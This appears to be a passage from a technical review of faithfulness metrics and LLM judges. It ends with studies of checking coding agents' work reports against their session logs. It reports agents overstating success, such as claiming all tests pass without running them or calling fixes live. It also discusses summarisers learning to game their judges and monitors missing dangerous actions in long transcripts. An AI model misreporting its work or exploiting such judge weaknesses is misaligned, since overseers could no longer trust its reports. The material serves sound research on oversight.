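As a judge, GPT-4o-mini passed nearly all of Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. It responded to corrections, mostly ignored rewording and gave no credit for empty sentences. It is also a small model, and at least some stronger ones follow the source more closely when it conflicts with what they know. LLM judges have done less well at checking answers to questions. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that strong general models sometimes passed responses with almost nothing in them. For summaries, though, crude padding is not a strong reason to distrust a judge's scores if nobody has used them to train or select the summariser.

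The reply doesn't carry over to a summariser trained against the judge. The empty sentences were built from phrases common in high-scoring summaries across all the metrics, and nobody searched for texts that GPT-4o-mini in particular would overrate. Training does that search automatically, scoring many thousands of attempts. In Ramprasad and Wallace's test, adding a sentence that asserted the summary was accurate barely raised the judge's score. The simulator and the answering model both learned assurances that did raise their judges' scores. The judges and tasks were different, so these results don't contradict each other, but a judge's resistance to a few fixed phrases doesn't show that it would resist all phrases of that type.

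A stronger judge would leave fewer errors to exploit, and a second judge not used in training can reveal some gaming. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the second judge's don't, the summariser is probably learning the first judge's biases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier signs of this, in which gains measured by a model's own grading did not appear under a stronger evaluator. But the two judges can share a bias, in which case both scores will rise together.

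The remaining check is to have people read the output. Pham and colleagues had annotators compare one model's sentences from before and after training with their modified reward. The share that the annotators found unsupported fell from 33% to 25%, so the improvement was not limited to the checker's scores. A team that trains a summariser of agents' logs would need to make the same comparison on its own logs and repeat it as training continues, because a judge that is reliable at first may not stay reliable.

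## Long and technical source records

Researchers developed most faithfulness metrics on news articles of a few hundred words. An agent's log can be a thousand times longer, and much of it is code, commands and error messages.

Many checkers can process only a limited amount of text. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, point out that such metrics cut off more than half of a long document on average. If the support for a correct claim is in the missing part, the claim looks unsupported.

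Faithfulness is also harder to check when the relevant lines are far apart. In the billing log, the clean test run and the push are on neighbouring lines, but in a real run they could be thousands of lines apart, with other test runs in between. Summaries of long records also compress more. The claim that an agent "spent most of the run debugging" may be supported by hundreds of lines, none of which is enough alone, and a search for the supporting passage will find many that look equally relevant.

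### Retrieval-based scoring

Bishop and colleagues got around the input limit by looking up a few relevant passages for each summary sentence and ignoring the rest of the source. Their method works with almost any metric designed for short texts.

1. Software splits the source and the summary into sentences. A small model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
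2. For summary sentence $s_j$, the software calculates the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of every source sentence. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The software keeps the *K* most similar source sentences.
3. It adds the *w* sentences before and after each of these, which gives *K* snippets, written $d_{j,k}^{(w)}$.
4. The chosen metric *M* scores the summary sentence against each snippet, and only the highest score counts.
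5. The average over all *m* sentences is the summary's score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} M\left(s_j,\; d_{j,k}^{(w)}\right)$$

Bishop and colleagues set *K* to 3 and *w* to 1. For *M* they used BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the sentence given the snippet. Scoring 15 summaries took 8 seconds, compared with 134 using every source sentence. Using three snippets didn't reduce agreement with their human labels, with a Kendall's τ of 0.61 compared with 0.575 for every source sentence.

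### Claims that no single passage can settle

Suppose the billing job had been much bigger, with a log of 2,400 lines. These are five of them:

- Line 212: Agent edits `billing.py`.
- Line 640: Agent runs the billing tests. Output: 41 passed, 0 failed.
- Line 1,105: Agent edits `tax.py`.
- Line 1,730: Agent runs the full test suite. Output: 187 passed, 3 failed.
- Line 2,388: Agent writes that all tests pass and the work is ready.

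The overseer receives this summary:

> The agent edited `billing.py`. It changed no other files. It ran tests six times. All tests pass.

Retrieval works well for the first sentence, which can be checked against line 212 alone. With *K* = 3 and *w* = 1, the metric scores each sentence against at most nine lines, or less than 0.4% of the log.

No snippet could establish the sentence about other files, even if it were true, because a line that records one edit doesn't rule out another edit elsewhere. A good checker would therefore give the sentence a low score whether it was true or false. In this log it is false, and the search might well find line 1,105, which contradicts it. But the formula keeps only the highest of the three scores, so a contradiction in one snippet has no effect if the checker overrates another.

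To check a claim that the agent ran tests six times, someone has to find every run and count them. The metric doesn't do this, because it scores each snippet separately and each snippet shows one run, or perhaps two.

"All tests pass" is the most worrying case. Suppose the checker scores this sentence 0.03 against line 1,730, where three tests fail, 0.88 against line 640, where a subset passes, and 0.97 against line 2,388, where the agent itself says that all tests pass. The sentence then gets 0.97 overall because it matches the agent's own claim. This could happen often, because a summary's wording usually resembles an agent's commentary more than it resembles raw test output. A developer could leave the commentary out of the search, but then claims about what the agent said or planned would lose their support.

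Increasing *K* doesn't solve any of these problems, since the metric would still evaluate each snippet on its own. Increasing *w* until the snippet covers the whole log would solve them, but there would be no retrieval step left.

### A stress test on fiction, law and science

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used three collections of long sources and applied retrieval-based scoring to six metrics: BARTScore, both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, UniEval and a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck.

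| Collection | Sources | Summaries | Average source (tokens) | Average summary (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | Science fiction stories | 260 | 6,131 | 12.5 |
| LexAbSumm | Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights | 351 | 10,840 | 4.2 |
| ScholarQABench | Groups of computer science papers | 100 | 14,652 | 43.2 |

The researchers made edits that should leave a summary's faithfulness unchanged, as Ramprasad and Wallace did in their tests on short documents. GPT-4o paraphrased each summary, simplified its sentences, replaced words with synonyms, narrowed its vocabulary, condensed it, rephrased statements with negatives, or added an unrelated sentence from the source.

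Scores moved most on the legal summaries. These are the averages for the original and for four of the seven edits:

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Condensed | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, second version | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
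| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Averages like these understate the instability, because rises on some summaries cancel falls on others. Mujahid and colleagues also averaged the size of each change, ignoring its direction. By that measure, AlignScore was the least stable metric on legal text, followed by SummaC's simple version and UniEval. All the metrics were more stable on the scientific papers, possibly because several papers in a group make the same point and a reworded claim can still match one of them. Adding an unrelated source sentence raised the average legal score on five of the six metrics, though only by 0.01 on UniEval.

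MiniCheck and UniEval look like the best of the six metrics until the last column, for negated summaries, where both lose more than half their score. Mujahid and colleagues count this as a failure to understand logically equivalent negatives, but the negated summaries may not be equivalent to the originals. When the team compared the edited summaries with the originals using an entailment model, it flagged between 54% and 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradictions, and never much more than 5% for the other edits. They argue that a sentence can look contradictory alone while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. Yet in the example they print, an original statement that certain models learn from observations has become "Data-driven neural solvers do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics".

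If many of the edits went wrong like this, a large fall in the score was correct, and the worrying metrics are those whose scores barely changed. AlignScore gave the negated science fiction summaries an average of 0.20, slightly more than the 0.18 it gave the originals.

Stable scores under harmless edits are weak evidence that a metric works. A metric that gave every summary 0.8 would be stable but would never detect an error. BARTScore changed least in absolute terms on the legal summaries, but its scores started so low that they had little room to fall. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, so they could measure only whether the scores moved, not whether they were right.

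The scores are also too low. Experts wrote the science fiction summaries, and most of the summaries are presumably faithful, yet AlignScore's average was 0.18 and the simple version of SummaC's was 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 would reject most of these summaries.

### Window size and information density

Mujahid and colleagues also varied how much context surrounded each retrieved sentence. On the legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 with no extra sentences to 0.52 with one on each side and 0.64 with two. MiniCheck's average rose from 0.47 to 0.60. The scores from both versions of SummaC changed little.

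They take this as a sign that most metrics benefit from more context. That is plausible for legal arguments, which often run over several sentences, but without labels nobody can tell whether the wider snippets contained real support or just more text to match by accident. A threshold chosen for one window size won't suit another, and MiniCheck shows how large the effect can be. Its average score on the unedited legal summaries was 0.84 in the main stress test, where it had the whole document, and 0.53 with three-sentence snippets. For science fiction, the two averages were 0.56 and 0.15.

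The last experiment looked at compressed claims. Mujahid and colleagues measured how similar a summary sentence is, on average, to all *n* sentences of its source:

$$\text{Sim}(s_j, D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\left(\mathbf{e}_j,\, \mathbf{e}_i^{D}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the embedding of the summary sentence and $\mathbf{e}_i^{D}$ that of source sentence *i*. A high value suggests a general claim that draws on many parts of the source, which the researchers call information-dense. A low value suggests a specific claim whose evidence is in one place.

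On legal and science fiction summaries, denser claims generally got lower scores. The decline was sharp for AlignScore and BARTScore and gradual for SummaC, while UniEval and MiniCheck were less affected. The general claims in the legal summaries may also have contained more mistakes, which would justify their lower scores. On the scientific papers, many metrics gave denser claims higher scores, again perhaps because of repetition between papers. Denser claims about agents' logs could score higher or lower. The logs are very repetitive, which could raise scores, but a claim such as "the agent struggled with the database connection" condenses many different events, which could lower them.

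### Human labels for long sources

Someone has to read a long source to check whether a metric has scored its summary correctly. Bishop and colleagues reduced this reading in LongSciVerify, a dataset of 15 medical and 15 physical-science articles, each summarised by three systems. Experts judged three sentences from each summary, and for each sentence they saw only two snippets of the article, picked by an embedding search.

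Kendall's τ with these labels was 0.61 for the retrieval-based metric on both sets of articles. Ordinary BARTScore, which read only the start of each article, reached 0.39 and 0.49, and FactCC was slightly below zero. But the labels favour retrieval, because if the search missed the support for a sentence, annotators would have marked the sentence unsupported, and a metric that relies on the same kind of search would tend to agree with them.

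Bishop and colleagues also used LongEval, an older collection of 40 labelled summaries whose annotators considered the entire article. There τ was only 0.29, which means that about 65% of pairs were in the same order, if there were no ties. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, scored 0.26. The two collections also differ in other ways, including the summarisers and how far annotators agreed, so the labelling method may not explain the whole gap.

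In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) got labels more cheaply from people who knew the full source by hiring annotators who had already read a recent novel for pleasure. The annotators judged 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books averaging 121,000 tokens. Each annotator still needed about 11 hours for the five summaries of one book, at a cost of $40 per summary.

The researchers then had language models judge 723 of the claims, 69 of which readers had marked as unfaithful. They varied how much of the book the models received. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for detecting unfaithful claims.

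| Judge | Text from the book | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by keyword search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The annotators' own quotations | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.58 |

Retrieved passages worked badly as evidence, but so did the quotations that annotators had picked, so better search would not have solved the problem. Half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, and one annotator said that the proper citation for claims about style or intent would be the entire book. Claude 3 Opus did best by a wide margin, but its F1 of 0.58 is still poor. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 42% of the unfaithful claims. These models are more than two years old, and the estimate is rough because it is based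 on only 69 unfaithful claims.

### Clinical trial summaries

Short sources can also be hard for a metric to handle. In Williams's study, a small entailment model scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trial records. The records are fairly compact, but they consist of structured fields, including one for numerical outcomes, and look very little like the sentence pairs that entailment models usually learn from.

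Williams checked the scorer against the judgement of one annotator, who rated 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness, such as accurate numbers and fair reporting of risks. Unsupported claims had the worst average rating, 1.55. The Spearman correlation between the entailment score and the overall human rating was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). For unsupported claims alone it was −0.06, so the scorer gave no useful information about the most common fault.

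Williams's explanation is that a plausible addition can score well because it doesn't contradict the record. That doesn't quite fit, since the score was the probability that a sentence *follows* from the record, so a mere addition should score low. A simpler explanation may be that nearly everything scored low. The three summarisers' average scores were 0.16, 0.17 and 0.25. If the model could not detect support in this kind of record, it would give supported and invented sentences similar scores.

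The entailment score rose slightly with extra medical literature, but this is no evidence that the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims, because the score was unrelated to such claims in the validation sample. Williams recommends treating entailment scores as a screening tool for general trends. A team that applied an off-the-shelf entailment model to agents' logs without labelling any summaries would know even less about whether its scores tracked unsupported claims.

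### Reading the whole record at once

Retrieval was a response to small input windows, and models now have much larger ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of one million tokens, enough for all but the longest runs, and Anthropic says the model stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. A judge given the whole log would at least have both the edit to `tax.py` and the three failed tests in its input. At the listed price of $10 per million input tokens, checking 20 claims in separate calls, each with a full window, would cost about $200, unless the provider charges less for repeated text.

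Some good evidence supports this approach. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about long documents, compared LLM judges with human labels for factual consistency. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the labels about 91% of the time, with kappas of 0.79 and 0.78 respectively. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, so the judges may not have had much room to do better. However, a single figure for each judge can't show whether agreement falls as documents get longer.

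*LongNovel* (2026) tested this directly with 600 summaries of fiction, half of them containing hallucinations. The sources came in four lengths. This is the balanced accuracy of several checkers, where guessing scores 50%:

| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7B) | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
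| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

MiniCheck was useless on this benchmark, although any answer in the wrong format counted as an error, which can push a score below 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. GPT-5.2's drop at the longest length could be chance, since only 100 summaries had sources that long and the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 82%. DeepSeek-v4-flash did not decline, so length doesn't harm every judge in this range. Training on similar examples made a very small model competitive with much larger ones.

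These figures have several weaknesses. The longer sources also had longer summaries, so a judge had more to read and more to check. Language models inserted many of the errors and supplied many of the labels, and two people checked 204 of the summaries. Summaries with small flaws could also count as free of hallucination, which is more lenient than the strict rule.

*LongNovel* also compared reading the whole text with a form of retrieval that split the summary into small pieces and accepted it only if every piece passed. GPT-5.2 gained one or two points with retrieval. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3, an older model, fell from 68% to 51%, which is about the level of guessing. Checking more pieces creates more chances to reject a summary by mistake, as with any metric that uses the lowest score among the pieces.

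### Finding a fact and adding up a record

A model that easily finds a single line in a long text may still be bad at questions that depend on the whole text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for questions of this kind. Each input contains many short items, and the questions ask, for example, which category is most common or whether a category became more frequent after a certain date. Each item is easy to judge alone, but the model has to judge them all and combine the results. A checker would have to do much the same to verify the claim "it ran tests six times".

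Most models scored below 50% with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Telling four of the models the correct category of every item raised scores by only 1 to 11 points, so most of the difficulty lay in collecting and counting the items. On transcripts of role-playing games, a retrieval system that let GPT-5 search for relevant passages scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 reading the full transcripts.

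Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4, which has a million-token context window, on both kinds of task. On RULER, which mostly tests fact-finding, it scored 0.95 at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. On *Oolong*-type questions, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.48. There were only 30 such questions at each length, and stronger models have come out since, but the contrast is large. So a judge that passes a fact-finding test at full length may still be unreliable on claims about a whole log.

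Classifying a transcript as safe or dangerous also requires attention to all of it. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger found that frontier models used as classifiers in 2026 missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. Reminding the model of its task at intervals in the transcript reduced the problem, as did running the check at several points as the transcript grew. Letting the model reason for longer usually helped too. Martin and Roger think better training could reduce the problem further.

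Another approach is to divide the reading. Sandlund trained a small open-weight model to split a document among copies of itself, each handling no more than 8,000 tokens, and to combine their answers. It did about as well as GPT-5.4 on the *Oolong*-type questions for documents longer than 40,000 tokens. For a log, each copy could list the files changed in its section, and ordinary software could merge the lists and count the files.

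The weak point is that each copy may leave out information when it passes on its results. When Sandlund's model had to find the most common words in a document, its score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000, because its way of combining partial results lost information. An error message that appears once in each of fifty sections of a log could disappear in the same way if every copy omits it as too rare to report.

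## Checking coding agents' reports against their logs

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 had language models check the claims in real coding agents' work reports. In one, the model agreed with a person only slightly more often than chance would predict. In the other, a detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims. Both studies took their reports from the same collection, so differences in agents or users are unlikely to explain much of the gap between their results.

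*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of coding-agent sessions from public code repositories whose developers had agreed to have their sessions logged. It stores the developers' prompts, the agents' messages, the tool calls and their outputs. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developers are early adopters who work in public, so results may not carry over to companies' private code.

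### How much of the log a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used an earlier release with 5,851 sessions and treated the agent's last message as its report. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, split each report into claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one tool call in the log. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. They also gave the model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. Compared with the log, these lists had an average F1 of 0.20, on a scale where 1 means nothing was missed or wrongly included.

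Both figures largely reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, even if it described many, as in "I ran the tests after every edit". Four claims could therefore cover at most 7% of 59 actions. A reader who correctly listed four actions would have an F1 of only 0.13. These measures don't show whether the missing actions mattered.

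A report that leaves out more of the log is also not a useful warning that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where this happened, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that when agents depart from their plans, their reports drift back towards the plan. They measured how well the order of actions in the report fitted the plan, and subtracted how well it fitted the log. The difference rose as agents strayed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. However, part of this correlation comes from the formula itself. If the agent carried out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so whatever in the report fits the plan must also fit the log. This means the difference can be positive only if the agent departed from the plan, so the correlation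 overstates how much reports drift.

### A checker that favoured the agent

To match claims with actions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first used simple rules. If a claim named a file or command, the software looked for the first log entry that contained the name. These rules settled 45% of the claims. For most of the rest, Haiku 4.5 received a selection of possible matches from the session's actions and judged whether they supported the claim.

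The researchers then tested Haiku's verdicts on 99 of these claims. A person who couldn't see the verdicts decided whether any action in the log supported each claim.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

They agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Cohen's kappa shows how little that is. The person accepted 36.4% of the claims and the model 66.7%. If their verdicts had been unrelated, both would have accepted 24.2% of the claims (0.364 × 0.667) and both would have rejected 21.2% (0.636 × 0.333). They would therefore have agreed on 45.5% by chance, which gives

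$$\kappa = \frac{0.556 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} \approx 0.185$$

The model's agreement was therefore less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. This estimate is rough, since the usual formula for 99 claims gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.34, wider than the published 0.11 to 0.26.

Kappa can also be low because one answer is much more common than the others. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported plain percentage agreement for their labels in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* for this reason. That doesn't explain the low kappa here, because neither answer dominated and the raw agreement was low too.

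Kappa weights both kinds of disagreement equally, but they are very different for an overseer. The model passed 37 of the 63 claims that the person rejected, and rejected only 7 of the 36 that the person accepted. Its mistakes mostly favoured the agent, by crediting it with work that the log didn't show. The person accepted only 29 of the 66 claims that the model passed, so more than half of its passes were wrong.

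The person rejected claims such as "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them, and "Created PR #117" (a pull request, or proposal to merge code changes), from an agent that had only inspected an existing test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from their overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims, and described it as a lower bound because the model was lenient.

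The check has limits. The researchers sampled claims from each of the model's verdict categories, so the totals of 66 and 33 partly reflect how they chose the sample. They report no second human coder. In an earlier round that allowed "partly supported" as an answer, the coder chose it in 77% of judgements, so many of the 99 claims were evidently borderline. Without that option, the coder tended to reject these claims and the model tended to accept them.

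### What agents get wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied claims that left less room for doubt, because the agent admitted they were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Tang and colleagues had collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something a coding agent did. The agent had misreported its own work in 23% of them, and this share grew over time even as such episodes became rarer overall. Yang and colleagues took 339 claims from that 23% and sorted them into four categories.

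| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done", but had pushed its changes to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the directory listing showed ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without having isolated the cause |
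| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. Two authors coded the claims independently, and their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.76 across the eleven subtypes.

In many of these cases the agent had done real work, and the log supported a narrower claim than the one it reported. One agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, which took 19 milliseconds, and told the user that the plugin should start normally. It hung when the user tried it. Because the log showed a successful start, a metric that scores each claim against its best-matching passage could easily have accepted the report. To reject it, a checker has to detect that the test covered less than the claim.

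The shares cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users are more likely to notice that a feature doesn't work than that a report named the wrong test, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims.

Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions to find out how common the problem is. The sample yielded 435 suitable reports. One author labelled the claims and another checked the labels. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 of those contained three or more. All 162 fail the strict rule. The true share could be higher, because the researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful if the log had too little evidence to settle it.

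Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a similar figure for the same collection. An LLM judge based on Claude Opus 5 found that agents had oversold their work in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions. It rated 1.8% of the sessions severe, meaning that the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

The similarity between 34.7% and 37% is probably something of a coincidence, because the two studies counted differently. Transluce's judge considered every message in a session, while Yang and colleagues considered one report. The judge also counted a claim that something worked as overselling if the agent had never checked, but Yang and colleagues did not call a claim unfaithful just because a test was missing.

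### FaithDetector and a plain prompt

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model receives the complete report and the relevant record of the session up to when the report was written, but nothing from afterwards, such as the user's complaints. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the record, guided by the four categories. For each claim it returns a verdict, the evidence and an explanation.

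For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| | Plain prompt | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 289 (60%) | 421 (87%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 195 | 63 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 78 | 42 |
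| Faithful claims passed | 1,794 | 1,830 |
| Macro-F1 | 80.42% | 93.06% |

Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. It overstates how useful the plain prompt would be to an overseer. Because about 80% of the claims were faithful, the plain prompt scored 92.9% on recognising faithful claims even though it missed two in five unfaithful ones. It scored 67.9% on finding unfaithful claims, compared with 88.9% for FaithDetector.

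In one example, an agent reported that it had built a list with infinite scroll, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch, but the plain prompt did not.

The same team devised the categories, built the detector around them and labelled the claims used to test it. They took some precautions, such as testing on reports they hadn't used in development and hiding the labels while matching the models' alarms to claims. But if the team reads words like "complete" more strictly than most developers would, FaithDetector's instructions would reflect that reading and the plain prompt's would not. Some of the 27-percentage-point gain could then come from following the team's conventions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share errors.

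FaithDetector and the labellers don't always agree. One agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file, as that command normally does. The labellers and the plain prompt accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed. Labels from developers outside the team would be a stronger test.

### Why the two studies differ

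Converted to kappa, the measure used for the 99 claims, the counts above give 0.61 for the plain prompt and 0.86 for FaithDetector, compared with 0.185 for Haiku 4.5. The studies differ in the model, the evidence it saw, the claims, the instructions and the labelling rules.

GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5, which probably accounts for part of the gap. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on customer-service runs. The models had to distinguish runs in which the agent falsely claimed success from runs in which it had succeeded. Each judge's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, where guessing gives 50%. No judge scored above 65% with any of the prompts, and adding the full task specification barely helped. A simple classifier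 trained on word frequencies reached about 83%, so the transcripts did contain useful clues, but the judges tended to trust confident closing messages. Better instructions made little difference with these older models, whereas GPT-6 Astra found 60% of the unfaithful claims in Yang and colleagues' test when asked a plain question, though judging single claims is a different task.

A checker's verdict also depends on how much of the run it sees. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's log lists the calls an agent made and their targets, but not the output, so it can show that the agent ran the tests but not whether they passed. Yang and colleagues included the tool records. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured this effect by showing judges the same run with and without some of its details. When they folded several steps into one, or hid the work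 of a sub-agent, the judges reached a wrong verdict or none in about 31% of the cases they had previously judged correctly. Restoring the details recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, although asking again would have recovered some of them anyway.

But full access is not sufficient. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared five checkers on 100 runs of a personal assistant, all using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. They scored each checker by its F1 for finding requirements the agent had failed to meet.

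| Checker | Final state of the system | Log of the run | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.92 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 |
| Sauron | Yes | Yes | 0.96 |

Sanayei and colleagues' checker, Sauron, did best, but another checker that could inspect the same two sources did worst. Sauron accepts a verdict only after a separate step has compared each piece of evidence with its source. In another test, with deliberately inserted faults, Sauron also beat two of the other checkers when they received the full log.

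Missing output may explain why so many of the 99 claims were borderline. It can't by itself explain why Haiku 4.5 was so lenient, because the person who coded the claims worked from the same material.

Those claims were also harder than average, because the rules had already handled the ones that named a file or command. If the rules were always right and the 99 claims were typical of those the rules didn't handle, the whole procedure would have agreed with a person on about 76% of claims (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.56), well short of FaithDetector's 96%. Even that estimate is generous, because the rules can be wrong. In the billing log, a rule that looks for the first mention of `billing.py` would match "The agent changed `billing.py`" to line 2, where the agent only opens the file.

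The best evidence on instructions comes from Yang and colleagues' comparison, which kept the model and the record the same. But unlike the plain prompt, FaithDetector has to check every claim, is told what kinds of error to expect and must cite evidence. A reasonable answer to the plain prompt could name only the two worst errors, and the evaluation would count every other claim as passed. Yang and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gain came from their error categories. A prompt that only asked for a verdict on every claim might have achieved much of it.

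In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) varied a judge model's instructions separately from the evidence it saw. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and had a 14-billion-parameter model judge the faulty and correct runs. When the model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged. When it saw the same steps but had to judge only the reply, it flagged 69% of those faults. It flagged none of the matching correct runs under either set of instructions.

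Neither instruction made the model check the agent's reply reliably. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise or action to the reply. When told to check each step, the model caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. For example, it accepted a false statement that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The test used a small model in one artificial setting, but it suggests that a judge that carefully reviews an agent's actions may not check what the agent says about them, and a work report needs that check.

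Finally, the labelling rules made agreement easier in Yang and colleagues' study. They set aside claims that the record couldn't settle and left them out of the detector's score, while Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coder had to accept or reject every claim. An overseer can't set such claims aside so easily, because real reports contain them. The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to run FaithDetector on the 99 claims and Haiku 4.5 on the 2,356, with the same people labelling both sets.

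### From one claim to a whole report

Of the 1,893 claims that FaithDetector passed, 1,830 were faithful, or 96.67%. That sounds safe, but an overseer usually relies on the whole report. If errors are independent, the chance that ten passed claims include at least one unfaithful claim is

$$1 - 0.9667^{10} \approx 0.29$$

For the plain prompt, where 90.20% of passed claims were faithful, it is about 0.64.

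Unfaithful claims tend to occur together, however. About 20.5% of the claims in the test were unfaithful, and reports averaged 5.8 claims. If unfaithful claims had been scattered at random, roughly 73% of reports of that length would have contained at least one, but only 37% of reports in the labelled sample did. If the unfaithful claims that FaithDetector misses also occur together, fewer than 29% of reports with ten passed claims would contain one, but those reports would contain more of them on average. For example, if missed claims always came in threes, the share would be about 11%.

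Clustering also makes alarms more useful, since one flagged claim is a reason to distrust the rest of the report. An overseer who reads the log whenever FaithDetector flags a claim may find others it missed, but this won't catch errors in reports where every claim passed.

The 96.67%, like the figures for GauntletScore, depends on the share of claims that were unfaithful. The next table varies only that share and keeps FaithDetector's error rates fixed (it misses 13.0% of unfaithful claims and flags 2.2% of faithful ones).

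| Unfaithful claims | Alarms that are right | Passed claims that are unfaithful | Chance that ten passed claims include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5% | 91% | 3.3% | 29% |
| 5% | 67% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.13% | 1.3% |

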